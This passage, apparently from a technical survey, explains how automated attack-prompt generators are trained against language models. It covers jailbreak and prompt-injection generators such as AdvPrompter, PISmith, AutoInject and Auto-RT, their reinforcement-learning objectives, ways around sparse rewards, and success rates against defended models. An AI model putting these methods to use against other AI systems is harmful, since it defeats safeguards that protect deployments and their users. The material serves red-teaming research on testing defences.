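Suppose a generator writes the right one of A and B 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. It scores 0.76 on goal 1 and 0.66 on goal 2, an average of 0.71, so its amortisation gap is 0.14. If it matched prompts to goals correctly less than about 64% of the time, it would score higher on average by writing C for both goals. Training on the average score may therefore push a weak generator towards C, a prompt that neither single-goal search would have reported.

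If the threshold problem requires an attack to succeed at least 70% of the time, A solves goal 1 and B solves goal 2. C solves neither, although it is the universal prompt with the best average.

The experiments on AdvPrompter show much the same pattern. Paulus and colleagues used 520 harmful requests and trained on 60% of them. The table gives percentage success rates on the training requests, with one attempt each. AutoDAN appears twice because they ran it once per request and also used it to find a universal suffix. The "warm start" version of AdvPrompter learned from suffixes optimised against a different model, Vicuna-13b, before normal training.

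| Target | AutoDAN, one search per request | AutoDAN, universal suffix | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 92.7 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| Vicuna-13b | 80.3 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2 7b | 20.9 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 91.2 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Falcon-7b | 100.0 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-12b | 100.0 | 94.5 | 89.5 | 92.7 |

For Vicuna-13b, the warm start used the target itself. On five of the six targets, the ordinary AdvPrompter falls between the universal suffix and the separate searches, usually closer to the universal suffix. On Pythia-12b, it does worse than the universal suffix.

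These differences measure the gap imperfectly. AdvPrompter's suffixes are more readable than AutoDAN's on most targets, so part of the loss comes from meeting a stricter requirement. GCG, which ignores readability, reached 99.1% on Vicuna-7b with one search per request, but its suffixes had a perplexity above 90,000, compared with 12 for AdvPrompter. The judge was also crude, as it looked for refusal phrases in the reply. When Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4 score the replies on held-out requests instead, AdvPrompter's single-attempt success rate on Mistral-7b fell from 54% to 35%, and GCG's universal suffix moved from last to first among the three methods compared.

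A separate search may also miss the best prompt, which makes the measured gap too small. For example, against Llama 2, the warm-started generator succeeded on 48.4% of the training requests when given ten attempts at each. Llama 2 always gave its most likely reply, so a given prompt either always worked or never did. A working prompt therefore existed for at least 48.4% of the requests, though AutoDAN had found one for only 20.9%. The warm-started generator succeeded on 23.4% with a single attempt, so its true gap was at least 25 percentage points.

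The warm start gave training a better starting point and raised the model's result on Llama 2 from 8% to 23.4% with the same number of weights. A gap can therefore arise because ordinary training fails to find better weights, even when the model has the capacity for them.

**New goals** also lower the generator's success rate, because it has to predict prompts for requests it never trained on. On Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter's single-attempt success rate fell from 56.7% on training requests to 33.4% on held-out ones, where AutoDAN's universal suffix reached 63.2%. *All you need to break LLMs* found no such drop. Its generator, trained on 60 goals, succeeded on 62% of those and 72% of the 40 held-out goals against a model with the circuit breakers defence. The paper attributes the higher held-out rate partly to easier goals. Each goal also got 512 attempts, which can hide a fall in the single-attempt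 success rate.

The gap should be smallest where prediction works best. According to Amos, that tends to be when solutions are predictable from the problem, the space of solutions is fairly small and the problems aren't too varied. The tutorial mostly concerns continuous problems in which the solution changes smoothly. In one example, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to match solutions that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch. Attack prompts are much less suited to prediction, since they're discrete and a small change in the goal may need an entirely different prompt.

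An attacker can shrink the gap by searching again after training. Amos calls a model semi-amortised if it uses the objective while producing its answer, and fully amortised if it doesn't. Paulus and colleagues tried a hybrid in which AdvPrompter suggests tokens and AutoDAN's search chooses among them. On 20 requests, it succeeded about as often as AutoDAN or more often, and ran roughly ten times faster. But the hybrid uses the target's token probabilities during the attack. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) skips attack training. It takes a pretrained model that can fill in text in any order, fixes the desired reply and samples prompts that would plausibly precede it. The paper argues that a modest number of samples is enough if the model already gives effective prompts a reasonable probability. *All you need to break LLMs* started from this method, and training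 raised the success rate on the 60 goals from 32% to 62% against circuit breakers and from 57% to 88% against the undefended Qwen2.5-32B.

### One attempt or several

The average in the generator's objective counts each prompt as a single attempt. Many attackers can try again, and a generator lets them do so with little effort. Papers therefore often report the success rate at $k$, the share of goals for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

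Suppose many shops use the same chatbot with different hidden instructions. Prompt A always works on 60% of these deployments and never on the other 40%, and prompt B does the reverse. The generator can't tell which deployment it is attacking.

| Attacker's method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pick A or B at random each time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
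| Send A first, then B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A generator trained to maximise average success on one attempt always writes A. Repeating A never helps, so 40% of the deployments look safe no matter how many attempts the tester makes. The random mixture does slightly worse on the first attempt and then far better. The best mixture depends on $k$. For two attempts, the generator should write A 60% of the time, which gives 0.76, and as $k$ grows the best mixture approaches an even split. Even the best mixture does worse than sending A and then B, because independent draws sometimes repeat a prompt.

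To write the objective generally, let $c$ be a case, meaning a goal on a particular deployment, and let $p_\theta(c)$ be the probability that one prompt from the generator succeeds on it. The expected success rate at $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-p_\theta(c))^k\big].$$

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this formula for models that solve maths and coding problems. Its slope with respect to $p_\theta(c)$ is

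$$k\,(1-p_\theta(c))^{k-1},$$

which shows how much a small improvement on one case is worth. With ten attempts, raising the probability of success from 0.01 to 0.02 lifts the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 18%. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only about 0.02 percentage points. *RSPO* (2025) makes the same point about a model that already succeeds half the time: ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand, so the model should spend its remaining probability on other answers. Training for many attempts thus moves effort towards hard cases, and training for one attempt gives every case equal weight.

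For any single case, the two objectives do not conflict, because whatever raises the chance of success at one attempt also raises it at ten. Barakat and colleagues show that the conflict appears only after averaging over cases that share a model's weights. If an update that helps with a hard case reduces success on easier ones, giving the hard case more weight can raise success at ten attempts and lower it at one. The conflict is closely related to the amortisation gap. Both depend on one set of weights serving many cases, so an unrestricted generator that could see the whole case would not face this trade-off.

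Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, measured the trade-off on maths problems. They trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to succeed in one attempt and another to succeed within eight. The first solved 22.2% of problems in one attempt and 42.6% within sixteen, while the second solved 20.7% and 48.4%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The size of the effect may not carry over to attacks, but the experiment shows that the choice of $k$ in training can change what a model learns. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces the idea of training for success within $k$ attempts to reinforcement learning research on the best result of several trials. It also notes that the idea extends to graded scores, where the objective is the expected highest score among $k$ attempts.

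Researchers often train attack generators to succeed on a single attempt, then test them over many. Yin and colleagues train theirs on average success but draw ten candidate prompts per case at evaluation. *All you need to break LLMs* trains its generator for average harm but reports success within 512 attempts. Such a test can still compare two generators fairly, even though neither was trained for the quantity the test measures.

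The number of attempts can also change which method looks best. On held-out requests against Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter's success rate trailed that of AutoDAN's universal suffix at one attempt, 33.4% to 63.2%, but led at ten, 87.5% to 84.9%. If every request had been equally easy, a 33.4% success rate per attempt would have given AdvPrompter about 98% within ten. The shortfall means that its successes were concentrated on some requests, while all or nearly all of its attempts on others failed.

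Even estimating success at $k$ takes some care. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on a goal, one succeeds, and the tester wants to know the chance of success within five. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 0.41, but this method is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis use an estimator that is correct on average. For $n$ attempts with $s$ successes, it is

$$1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

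the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success. Here it gives 0.5, because half of the groups of five include the successful attempt.

Training for success within $k$ attempts still doesn't solve the set version of the attack problem, which is to find every prompt above the threshold. If one prompt always works on every deployment, a generator that writes only that prompt scores 1 for every value of $k$ and gains nothing by finding a second. *Active Attacks* (2025) warns that maximising the judge's score alone leads a generator to exploit a few high-scoring kinds of prompt. A larger $k$ counters this only where those few kinds fail in some cases.

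## How can the generator learn when the target gives no gradients?

Training the generator requires estimating how its average expected harm changes with each of its weights. That average depends on the target, which a black-box attacker can't see inside. But the weights affect only which prompts the generator writes, not how the target replies to a given prompt, so the attacker can estimate the gradient without differentiating the target.

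### The score-function gradient

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, go through the derivation for a trained attacker. Call the generator's objective $R(\theta)$ and write its average over prompts as a sum:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\sum_x \pi_\theta(x\mid g)\,h_g(x).$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ contains the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta R=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\sum_x h_g(x)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x\mid g).$$

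No one can add this up over $10^{100}$ prompts. Sampling prompts from the generator can't estimate it directly either, because the terms no longer have probabilities as weights. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ puts the probabilities back. Writing $h_g(x)$ as an average over replies then gives

$$\nabla_\theta R=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(g,x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid g)\big].$$

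The attacker can compute everything inside the brackets, because $J$ is a number from the judge and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ depends only on the generator, whose weights the attacker holds. The target only supplies the reply $y$. Each training step makes the sampled prompt more likely, in proportion to the reply's score. One reply per prompt is enough for the estimate to be right on average.

Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score function (unrelated to the judge's score), and reinforcement learning researchers call the method REINFORCE. Geisler and colleagues apply the same identity to the target's replies instead of the generator's prompts, so their attack needs the target's gradients.

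The estimate is very noisy. Suppose the shop's tester has a generator that can write only two messages. Message A gets the forbidden code 30% of the time and message B gets it 10% of the time. A single weight sets the log-odds of writing A, and the generator currently writes each message half the time. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A success with A gives an estimate of 0.5, a success with B gives −0.5, and a failure gives zero. The average is 0.05, which is the true slope, but a single estimate is typically off by about 0.22. Averaging the estimates from about 475 prompts reduces that error to 0.01.

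Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged because the generator's probabilities always add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. If A and B succeeded 90% and 70% of the time, the slope would still be 0.05, but a baseline of 0.8 would cut the typical error from 0.44 to 0.19. The baseline also means that a failure makes its prompt less likely, instead of having no effect.

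### Comparing attempts within a group

An older method called PPO gets its baseline from a second trained model that predicts the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, does without that model. The generator writes $K$ prompts for the same goal, and each prompt's reward $r_i$ is compared with the group's average $\bar r$:

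$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. $A_i$ is the prompt's advantage. Every token in the prompt gets the same advantage, so the method can't tell which words mattered.

The quantity that training increases, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets it out, is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_i\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_i\mid g)}.$$

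Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the generator at the time it wrote the group. At the first update $\rho_i=1$, and the gradient is the score-function gradient with $A_i$ in place of the judge's score. The ratio allows a few more updates on the same group. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, clipping removes any gain from moving a prompt's probability more than 20% in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. The standard version also includes a KL penalty.

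Suppose one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds. Its advantage is 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. The advantages always add up to zero, so the single success gets as much weight as all the failures together.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective slightly. In a large group, a goal with success probability $p$ has its ordinary gradient multiplied by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 when $p = 0.5$ and about 10 when $p = 0.01$. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to goals where the generator nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so it doesn't quite maximise average expected harm.

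### When every attempt fails

If all 16 prompts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 succeed. If each prompt has a 0.001 chance of success, the probability that all 16 fail is $0.999^{16}$, or about 98%, so only about one group in 63 contains a success. A group would need 693 prompts to have an even chance of containing one.

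One response is to skip groups whose samples all have zero advantage. *Rewarding the Unlikely* keeps a buffer of samples with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when the buffer is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the attacker has still used queries on the discarded samples. Yin and colleagues object that this filtering assumes a reasonable share of the training cases are neither too easy nor too hard. Against a strong defence, it would discard almost the whole batch. An attacker usually can't start with an easier target, the way someone training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems.

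Yin and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained PISmith, their prompt-injection generator, against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions hidden in documents. With plain GRPO and a yes-or-no reward, the generator overfitted to the few prompts that happened to work, so its entropy collapsed and it stopped trying anything new. Even when it kept exploring, the many failures in each group diluted the learning signal from the rare successes.

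PISmith adds a bonus for entropy $H$, but only while entropy is below a cap:

$$\text{bonus}=\begin{cases}c(\bar r)\,H(\pi_\theta) & \text{if } H(\pi_\theta)<H_{\text{cap}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The coefficient $c$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0, so the bonus encourages exploration most when attacks are failing. When almost every group is empty, the bonus is nearly the only thing changing the weights. Without the cap, it would make each token more and more random until the prompts became gibberish.

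PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful prompt by

$$w(\bar r)=1+4\times\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\qquad\text{when }\bar r<0.5,$$

and leaves it alone otherwise. With one success in PISmith's groups of 15, the multiplier is about 4.5. The success then gets a weight of 16.7, against a total of 3.7 for the failures.

For a single goal, this reweighting changes the size of the average update but not its direction, because making successes more likely and making failures less likely push the generator the same way on average. Across goals, it gives the hard ones more influence. The entropy bonus does change what the generator is trained to do, because it rewards varied prompts whether or not they succeed. PISmith drops the KL penalty, which Yin and colleagues think would hold the generator too close to a model with no knowledge of attacks.

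They tested the two additions by removing each in turn. The table gives the average success rate with one attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B across 13 benchmarks covering question answering, retrieval and long documents.

| Version | Success at one attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.05 |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 0.09 |
| PISmith without the reweighting | 0.57 |
| Full PISmith | 0.87 |

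The reweighting adds 0.30 when the entropy bonus is present. Without the bonus, reweighting and dropping the KL penalty together add only 0.04. This makes sense, since reweighting can only amplify successes that the generator finds.

Plain GRPO did much better on easier targets, which supports the idea that sparse rewards were the problem. On InjecAgent, a test of injection attacks on models that use tools, it succeeded on 61% of single attempts against GPT-4.1-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. PISmith reached at least 95% against all four.

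PISmith trained its generator on only 100 question-answering cases. Ten passes over them, with 15 prompts per case, took 15,000 queries to the target. Testing ten prompts on each of 1,700 cases took another 17,000. The three search methods needed between 74,000 and 194,000 queries for the same cases and averaged at most 0.21. The generator's instructions already described the general form of the attack, so training improved a strategy that people had supplied. This probably made the first successes easier to find, but plain GRPO had the same instructions, so they don't explain the difference in the table.

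Yin and colleagues raised the success rate at one attempt from 0.87 to 0.99 by adding 100 training cases from each of two other benchmarks, which increased both the amount and the variety of data. Those two benchmarks were also among the 13 in the test, but even perfect scores on both would account for less than a third of the gain. On AgentDojo, where an agent has to carry out a whole harmful action with the right details, training on a second set of tasks raised the score against GPT-5-nano from 0.24 to 0.52, so some of the target's apparent resistance was due to the attacker's limited training.

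### Giving failures different scores

PISmith still has to find a successful attack by chance before it can learn. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, which is designed to rank failed attempts. It asks a second language model whether each new attempt looks more likely to work than the best one so far, and includes that model's probability of "yes" in the reward. Because this probability comes from the second model, AutoInject needs no token probabilities from the target. Attempts in a group then receive different rewards even when they all fail, so GRPO can learn from them.

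The drawback is that the comparison model may be wrong about what works. AutoInject adjusts the weight on the comparison reward during training so that real successes can dominate once they appear. But if every attempt in a group fails and only the comparison reward varies, it determines the whole update regardless of its weight. Halving the weight halves both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by, so the advantages stay the same.

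AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best of six hand-written templates. The templates involved no training, so the difference doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed. AutoInject trains on one pair of goal and user task at a time, with up to 260 queries for each pair. Trained this way, it works more like a separate search for every goal than like an amortised generator, although some of the resulting text transfers to other tasks and models.

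### Learning from ranked pairs

A judge that gives graded scores can rank failures without a second model, because some failures are closer to success than others. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* builds on this in a method called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). It repeats a cycle:

1. The generator writes prompts for every goal, and the judge scores the target's reply to each.
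2. For each goal, the highest-scoring prompts become "chosen" examples, provided they score at least 0.35, and the lowest-scoring ones become "rejected" examples.
3. The procedure pairs the best chosen prompt with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
4. Training on the pairs updates the generator, which then writes a new set of prompts.

In the main experiments, a cycle used 15,360 prompts for 60 goals, or about 256 per goal. Only the top eight and bottom eight prompts for each goal could enter the pairs, so a cycle produced at most about 480 pairs. Ablations suggested that a few good pairs work better than many mediocre ones.

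The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method originally developed to train chatbots on human preferences. For a chosen prompt $x^+$ and a rejected prompt $x^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid g)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^-\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid g)}\right],$$

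where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference model holds the generator back. The loss falls as the generator comes to favour the chosen prompt over the rejected one more than the reference model does. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x^+\mid g)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x^-\mid g)\big].$$

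This contains the same $\nabla\log\pi$ as REINFORCE, and the target again affects training only through the scores, which decide how the prompts are paired. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ shrinks as the generator learns to separate a pair, so training concentrates on pairs it still gets wrong.

IHO's main advantage is that **it can reuse its queries**. REINFORCE needs prompts from the current generator, and GRPO's ratio can correct only for small changes in the generator since it wrote the group. IHO's pairs stay usable because which prompt scored higher doesn't depend on the generator. In one ablation, the average judge score kept improving for roughly 120 passes over the same pairs, with new queries needed only for occasional progress checks. The total is still large, at about 92,000 prompts over six cycles, or roughly 1,500 per goal, not counting those checks.

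The DPO loss is only a proxy for expected harm. It uses the order of the scores and ignores their size, so a chosen prompt that scored 0.4 can count as much as one that scored 0.95. It depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected prompts, so it can improve while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected prompt's falls faster. It also ignores every prompt outside the pairs. Each prompt is scored on a single reply, so if the target's replies are random, some prompts may be chosen only because that reply happened to be harmful.

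The generator fills in hidden tokens in any order, which makes the exact probability of a whole prompt hard to compute. Training therefore uses the probabilities of hidden tokens as another approximation. In the first cycle, many rejected prompts were empty or gibberish, so the pairs containing them mostly taught the generator to write coherent text.

IHO checks its progress against the real objective. It stops each cycle when the average judge score of newly written prompts stops improving, and keeps the version that scored highest. Against Qwen2.5-7B, scores moved steadily towards the harmful end over the cycles. But a higher average doesn't always mean more successes. In a test with an ordinary left-to-right generator against circuit breakers, the average score on training goals rose from 0.07 to 0.31, while the share of goals scoring above 0.8 fell. The paper suggests that the generator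 had learned to ask for less harmful things.

Ranking doesn't remove the sparse-reward problem either. If no prompt for a goal scores at least 0.35, that goal produces no pairs, just as an empty group produces no update. With a yes-or-no judge, this would happen for every goal the generator hadn't yet achieved, so IHO needs graded scores.

### Training on a stand-in

A generator can also get more signal by training on a stand-in for the target. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter on Vicuna and used it against GPT-4. In the *RL-ATTACK* experiments on chatbots, Chen and colleagues never queried the target during training. They used Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and rewarded their generator for reducing the classifier's confidence in the correct label and for keeping the prompt similar to the original request. Because they ran the classifier themselves,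 they could read its confidence, which changes a little with almost every edit.

Training the attacker to fool a classifier gets rid of sparse rewards by changing the objective, but a prompt that fools the classifier may still get a refusal or a useless answer from the chatbot. The trained attacker beat an untrained version of itself in all six settings, so some of the learning did transfer. It also beat PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, in four of the six.

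Training on a stand-in can even work better than training on the target. IHO succeeded on 92.5% of goals against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, when trained on Qwen2.5-32B, and on 85% when trained on GLM itself. The paper's explanation is that Qwen is less robust, so the generator succeeded more often early in training. However, generators trained on weak models did poorly against much stronger ones.

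RL-Hammer, a generator that several of these papers use as a baseline, trains on a weak and a strong target together. When Yin and colleagues ran it with an undefended Llama model as the weak target, it averaged 0.48 against Meta-SecAlign-8B, far better than plain GRPO but well below PISmith. Training also took about twice as many queries. They suspect the two targets gave conflicting signals. On one long-document benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 61% for PISmith.

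A developer, unlike an outsider, can also train the target. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. Joint training probably also helps with sparse rewards, because the defenders are weakest early in training, when the attacker is least skilled.

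### A weakened copy of the target

The ideal stand-in would share the target's weaknesses but give way more easily. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, make one by fine-tuning the target on harmful answers until it becomes less safe. Their generator writes general strategies for rewording requests, and a second model applies each strategy to a particular goal. Every attack prompt then goes to both the target and the weakened copy, and the reward adds up the results:

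| Weakened copy | Target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| safe reply | any reply | 0 |
| harmful reply | safe reply | 1 |
| harmful reply | harmful reply | 2 |

The middle row provides the extra signal. A prompt that beats only the copy still gets some reward, which can lead the generator towards prompts that beat both models. The first row assumes that a prompt which fails on the copy would also fail on the target. Liu and colleagues found this to be true in most cases, but when it isn't, the generator gets no reward for a prompt that would have beaten the target.

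**The altered reward can have a different optimum.** Suppose one strategy beats the copy on all ten goals and the target on none, while another beats both on four goals and neither on the rest. The first scores 10 points and the second scores 8, so training favours the strategy that never works on the target. This can happen even if every prompt that beats the target also beats the copy.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward lacks the usual guarantee that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that the guarantee holds if the extra reward for each step is the difference between some function's values after and before the step. These differences cancel when added up, so the total doesn't depend on the steps taken. A bonus for beating the copy doesn't cancel, because it depends on which prompt the generator finally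 writes.

The choice of copy therefore matters. A copy too similar to the target adds little signal, and one that is too weak rewards almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues make a series of increasingly weakened copies and look for inversions, where a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt but a weaker model later in the series gives a safe one. For each model, they count how often it is the first in the series to show an inversion. A sudden rise suggests that fine-tuning has started to disrupt the model as well as weaken it, so they pick the last copy before the rise. On the six targets where they compared the options, this choice gave the best attacks. It makes the copy a better guide, but it doesn't rule out cases like the ten-goal example.

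Liu and colleagues describe Auto-RT as needing only the target's text output, but fine-tuning a copy of the target requires its weights. They had the weights for 16 open models. For two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they simulated black-box access and weakened the model temporarily by putting harmful examples in the prompt. An outsider could do the same through an ordinary interface if it accepts long enough messages and no filter blocks the examples. Auto-RT's success rate was about 15% on Llama and 14% on Qwen, compared with 5% on each for ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of that improvement came from a separate change, which stops an attempt early if it breaks a constraint.

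The ablation on the 16 open models isolates the effect of the copy. Adding the weakened-copy reward to ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate on 15 of them, and the average went from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose from 6% to 25% on Gemma 2 2B but barely changed on Llama 3 8B. These rates count only successes against the real target, so the generators did not just learn to beat the copy. When successes are rare, a reward with a slightly wrong optimum can produce a better generator than a correct reward that is almost always zero.

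## What happens when constraints become penalties?

Training raises a single number, the reward. The formal attack problem also has requirements, such as keeping the goal and reading as natural text, and a prompt that breaks one is disqualified however well it works. Designers usually handle a requirement by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a prompt breaks it. A prompt can then offset the penalty by succeeding more often, so the generator with the highest reward after penalties may not solve the original problem.

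### Two constrained objectives

For Auto-RT, their generator of rewording strategies, Liu and colleagues start from a problem with explicit limits:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(g,x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(g,x,y)\le c_i\ \text{ for each } i.$$

Each $f_i$ measures one kind of fault, and $c_i$ is the most of it the attacker will accept. Auto-RT has two such constraints. A language model checks whether the reworded request has the same intent as the original, and a second check penalises strategies that resemble earlier ones. Auto-RT mentions natural text as a common constraint but doesn't include it.

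Zhao and colleagues put harm itself among the constraints. Their generator, DiveR-CT, is meant to solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(x,y)\ge s,\quad G(x)\le 0.1\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

$J$ is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, and $s$ is the minimum the attacker wants. $G$ is another classifier's probability that the prompt is not clean text. (The sign in one appendix formula would make this limit impossible to break, but the listed settings imply the version given here.) $R$ contains novelty rewards, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty.

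A minimum score is used because a tester hardly cares whether a reply scores 0.83 or 0.96, and the classifier is too imperfect for the difference to mean much. Once a prompt scores above the minimum, the generator can be rewarded for making it different but not for making it more harmful, which suits the set version of the attack problem.

### From limits to weights

Lagrange multipliers are the standard way to turn a limit into a penalty. Suppose $c(x)$ measures a fault in a prompt, and the average fault must be at most $d$. The constrained problem is equivalent to

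$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x)]-d\big)\Big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of fault. If a generator exceeds the limit, the inner bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the whole expression as low as we like. If the generator stays within the limit, the lowest value comes from $\lambda=0$ and the penalty disappears. The maximum must therefore be at a generator that stays within the limit.

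If $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, the term $\lambda d$ is constant and can be dropped, which leaves the weighted sum $r(x)-\lambda c(x)$. Most attack generators train on a sum like this, with one weight per requirement.

A limit on every prompt would need a separate multiplier for each one, and there are far too many prompts for that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they instead limit the average over all prompts and replies. They justify this on the grounds that red-teaming has no strict output requirements. In other uses of constrained reinforcement learning, such as keeping a machine safe, one violation can do real damage.

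### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose the shop's tester has a generator that can write two kinds of message. Natural messages get the forbidden discount code 20% of the time, and gibberish gets it 90% of the time. If a share $q$ of the messages are gibberish, the success rate is

$$0.2(1-q)+0.9q=0.2+0.7q.$$

| Rule | Gibberish among messages | Success rate | Gibberish among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
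| No gibberish at all | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| At most 10% gibberish on average | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| Fixed penalty below 0.7 per gibberish message | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed penalty above 0.7 per gibberish message | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Under the 10% limit, the best generator makes a full 10% of its messages gibberish, because gibberish succeeds much more often than natural messages do. Of every 100 messages, 18 are natural successes and 9 are gibberish successes. A tester who reads only the successes therefore finds that a third of them are gibberish, about three times the limit.

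Discarding the gibberish afterwards leaves 18 successes per 100 attempts, slightly fewer than the 20 from a generator that never writes gibberish. A reported success rate of 27% is about a third higher than the 20% a real customer could achieve.

A generator can also use its whole allowance on one goal. With ten equally common goals, it could write natural messages for nine and only gibberish for the tenth. Gibberish would still average 10% of messages, but the tester would have no evidence about natural attacks on the tenth goal.

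A fixed penalty $\lambda$ changes the objective to $0.2+(0.7-\lambda)q$, which is linear in $q$. If $\lambda = 0.7$, every mixture scores the same. Otherwise, the maximum is at one end of the range of $q$, so no fixed penalty makes 10% the single best choice.

Setting the limit on the average to zero would bring back the per-prompt rule. But a classifier that returns probabilities almost never returns exactly zero, so no generator could meet that limit, and a multiplier that rises after every violation would keep rising.

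### Weights that adapt during training

DiveR-CT adjusts its multipliers as it trains. After each batch, the rule is

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\hat C,$$

where $\hat C$ is the batch's average fault minus the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If 30% of a batch is gibberish and the limit is 10%, a multiplier of 1 rises to about 1.04, ignoring a small momentum term. If the batch is below the limit, the multiplier falls. A cap stops it from growing indefinitely. In one run that Zhao and colleagues plot, the multiplier for harm shot up to the cap at the start, when the generator was furthest from the required score.

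In the shop example, the multiplier would hover around 0.7. Whenever it rose above that value, the generator would drift towards natural messages, the multiplier would fall, and the generator would drift back. In the real runs, the average harm score similarly rose and fell in waves, and the multiplier followed with a short delay. The limit may therefore hold over a whole run without holding at every step.

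This would be a serious fault in a generator intended for later use, but Zhao and colleagues mainly want the prompts it writes during training. They think the waves even help, because a generator that has fallen below the required score recovers by moving to new topics. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, warns that multipliers are sensitive to their update rate and proposes a more stable update rule, though for DiveR-CT, rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 made little difference.

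The main comparison is with CRT, a method from *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). CRT trains a generator on a weighted sum of harm, novelty, entropy and the KL penalty, with fixed weights. In the DiveR-CT experiments, the sum also includes a gibberish penalty. The target was a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, and each run produced 512,000 prompts. A prompt succeeded if the classifier scored the reply above 0.5 for toxicity. The last two columns give Vendi scores, which estimate how many effectively different prompts a sample contains, so a higher score means more variety.

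| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and KL penalty only, fixed weights | 0.885 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| CRT, harm weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.526 | 0.076 |
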